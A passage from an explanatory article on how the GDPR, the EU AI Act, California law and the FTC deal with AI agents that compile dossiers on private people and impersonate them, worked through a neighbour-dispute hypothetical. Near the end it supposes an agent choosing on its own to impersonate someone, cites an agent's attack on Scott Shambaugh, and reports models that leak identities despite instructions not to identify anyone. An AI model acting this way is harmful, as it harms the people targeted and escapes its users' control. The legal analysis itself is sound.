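The platform also does not cover brokers that have not registered. He and colleagues found that 71.7 percent of the brokers on the removal services' lists were not registered in any of the four US states that kept a register. Some of them may not have been required to register, and California's list has since grown, from 528 brokers in 2024 to more than 650. Brokers can also collect the same facts again, but Jackson writes that the request stays in force and repeats every 45 days.

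### Whom each law binds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds "controllers", meaning any company, public body or individual that decides why and how to process personal data. A controller needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's interests. If it collects the data from a source other than the person, it generally has to inform them within a month. A company that openly compiled dossiers on private people would struggle to meet these conditions.

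The GDPR does not apply to individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book. The European Court of Justice has narrowly interpreted the same exemption in an earlier law. In 2003 it held that the exemption did not cover a Swedish parish volunteer who had described her colleagues on a public website. In 2014 it ruled similarly on a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, which could include the company behind an agent.

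The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the start date for its transparency duties. Companies that supply AI systems must design them so that people who deal with one directly are told it is an AI, unless this is obvious. People who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, unless they use the AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio or video, so a written post does not count as one. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving suppliers of systems already on the market more time to meet a related duty to mark AI output so that software can recognize it.

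California's Delete Act, which created the deletion platform, places duties on data brokers but not on their customers or on people who run agents. A broker that ignores a deletion request can be fined $200 per request for each day of delay.

Since April 1, 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has prohibited posing as a business or government agency, or falsely claiming a connection with one, in the course of commerce. This rule covers a caller who pretends to be from a bank, for example. In 2024 the FTC also proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, and to companies that supply tools they have reason to know people are using for unlawful impersonation. The rule that took effect in April includes neither extension.

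Doxxing laws vary by country and state, and usually depend on the offender's purpose. Since January 2024, Dutch law has made it a crime to obtain or spread someone's personal data in order to frighten them, cause them serious nuisance or seriously hinder their work. California punishes people who publish someone's identifying details electronically to make them fear for their safety and to get others to harass them. Victims there have also been able to sue since 2025. A separate California law makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online, credibly and without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone.

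| Law | Person who gives the order | Agent's developer | Data broker | Website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Outside household activity | When it processes the data | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, transparency | Professional use only | Yes | Only if it supplies or uses AI | Only if it supplies or uses AI |
| Delete Act | No | Only if it is also a broker | Yes | Only if it is also a broker |
| FTC rule of 2024 | When posing as a business or agency | Only if it is the impostor | Only if it is the impostor | Only if it is the impostor |
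| Doxxing laws | With the required purpose | With the required purpose | With the required purpose | With the required purpose |

### A dossier on a neighbour

Erik is angry with his next-door neighbour, Ruth, because she complained about his music. He has an agent compile a dossier on her. It finds her employer, her sister's name and an old bankruptcy, and he keeps the file on his laptop. A month later he has the agent open an account in Ruth's name and use it to post on the town's public forum that she reports her neighbours to the tax office.

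If Erik and Ruth live in Utrecht, the household exemption probably protects him for the first month. Ruth could cite the ruling on the security camera and argue that investigating a neighbour goes beyond his household, but no clear rule settles the point. If he obtained the data to frighten her, he has already committed a crime under Dutch law, but a prosecutor would have to prove that purpose from the file, and Ruth does not know the file exists.

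If the agent's developer runs the searches on its servers, the GDPR applies to its handling of Ruth's data, although it may argue that it only follows Erik's instructions and that he alone decides the purpose. If Erik runs an open-weight model on his laptop, the developer never receives her data. The websites and brokers that supplied the facts still have their own duties, and Ruth can object to what they hold once she finds out about it.

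Once Erik posts the announcement publicly on the forum, his use of Ruth's data is no longer a household activity, so he needs a legal basis for it. He is unlikely to have one for a false statement in her name. She can complain to the Dutch data protection authority or sue him. She can also report the post to the forum, which may become liable under the EU's Digital Services Act if it knows of illegal content and leaves it up.

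The AI Act does little for Ruth, because Erik is a private user and his post is text. Even labeling the post as AI-written would not help much, since readers could assume Ruth had asked an AI to write it. But if her friends reply and the agent answers them, the company that supplied the agent should have designed it to disclose that it is an AI.

In Sacramento, neither the Delete Act nor the FTC's rule would stop Erik from compiling the dossier. If Ruth had used the deletion platform, the agent might have found less in brokers' files, but the bankruptcy is a public record. California's stalking and harassment laws generally require conduct directed at the victim, and Ruth has not yet experienced any.

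Once Erik posts in Ruth's name, the state's online impersonation law fits well if readers would believe the post and he meant to harm her. The doxxing law would apply only if he also published identifying details, such as her address, to make others harass her. The FTC's rule still would not apply, because she is neither a business nor a government agency. The forum is probably not liable, because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from claims over what their users post.

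The case would be harder if Erik had only told the agent to "sort out the problem with Ruth" and the agent had chosen to impersonate her. California's law requires him to have acted knowingly, so he could deny ordering the impersonation, as the operator of MJ Rathbun denied ordering the attack on Scott Shambaugh. Ruth might still sue him for carelessness, but courts have rarely had to decide how closely a private person must supervise an agent.

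In both places, the law does little to restrict Erik while he is only collecting facts. This is the strongest argument for the legal limits that Paleka and colleagues call for. Legislators could instead place a duty on developers, but they would have to decide which part of the agent's work it covers. When Wen and Li instructed their 12 set-ups not to identify anyone, the average share of people identified fell from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. Yet in 37 percent of the cases where the model withheld the name, its searches had already retrieved it, and in 58 percent of them it still described the person in revealing detail. If the rule only prohibited agents from naming people, Erik could use such a description to find the name with one more search.

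### Free speech and journalism

Laws against publishing personal facts can also punish people for telling the truth. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the US Supreme Court ruled that a newspaper was not liable for printing a rape victim's name, which it had lawfully obtained from a police report. An American law against publishing true facts about private people would therefore probably fail in court, especially if the facts came from public records.

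The California laws avoid much of this problem by requiring a harmful purpose. A ban on impersonation restricts speech even less, because Erik can criticize Ruth under his own name, and a parody that nobody would believe is not a credible impersonation. An official could still accuse critics of doxxing for publishing the address of the office where they plan to protest, and even a failed prosecution may frighten people into silence.

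Limits on collecting facts threaten journalists more than limits on publishing them. A reporter who investigates a councillor's property deals compiles much the same file as Erik did. The GDPR requires EU countries to make exceptions for journalism where these are needed to protect free expression, but each country writes its own, so a reporter's freedom depends partly on where they work. The Delete Act does not cover public records, so both reporters and stalkers can still use them.

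A test of purpose, as in the Dutch law, distinguishes Erik from the reporter better than a ban on dossiers would. But the law can usually be enforced only after somebody has revealed their purpose, often by doing harm. Legislators could add stricter rules for a few kinds of data, such as the home addresses of people with court protection against a violent partner, which reporters seldom need to publish.

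### Enforcement across borders

Erik could buy data from a broker in one country, use a model from another and post on a forum in a third. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that monitor people in the EU, but regulators may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets there. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches, €30.5 million. The authority noted that earlier fines from other European regulators did not seem to have changed the company's conduct.

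Regulators can still act against businesses within their jurisdiction. For example, they can order a search engine to remove links, or they can prohibit local companies from buying a foreign broker's data. These measures make an illegal service harder to find and less profitable, but they do not shut it down.

Court orders are often easier to enforce against individuals than against distant companies. Erik lives next door to Ruth, and a local court can order him to pay damages and leave her alone. She first has to prove that he was behind the account, which may require records from the forum and the AI company. If the forum is abroad, getting its records may take longer than the rest of the case. If Erik used an open-weight model, no AI company has records of what he did with it.
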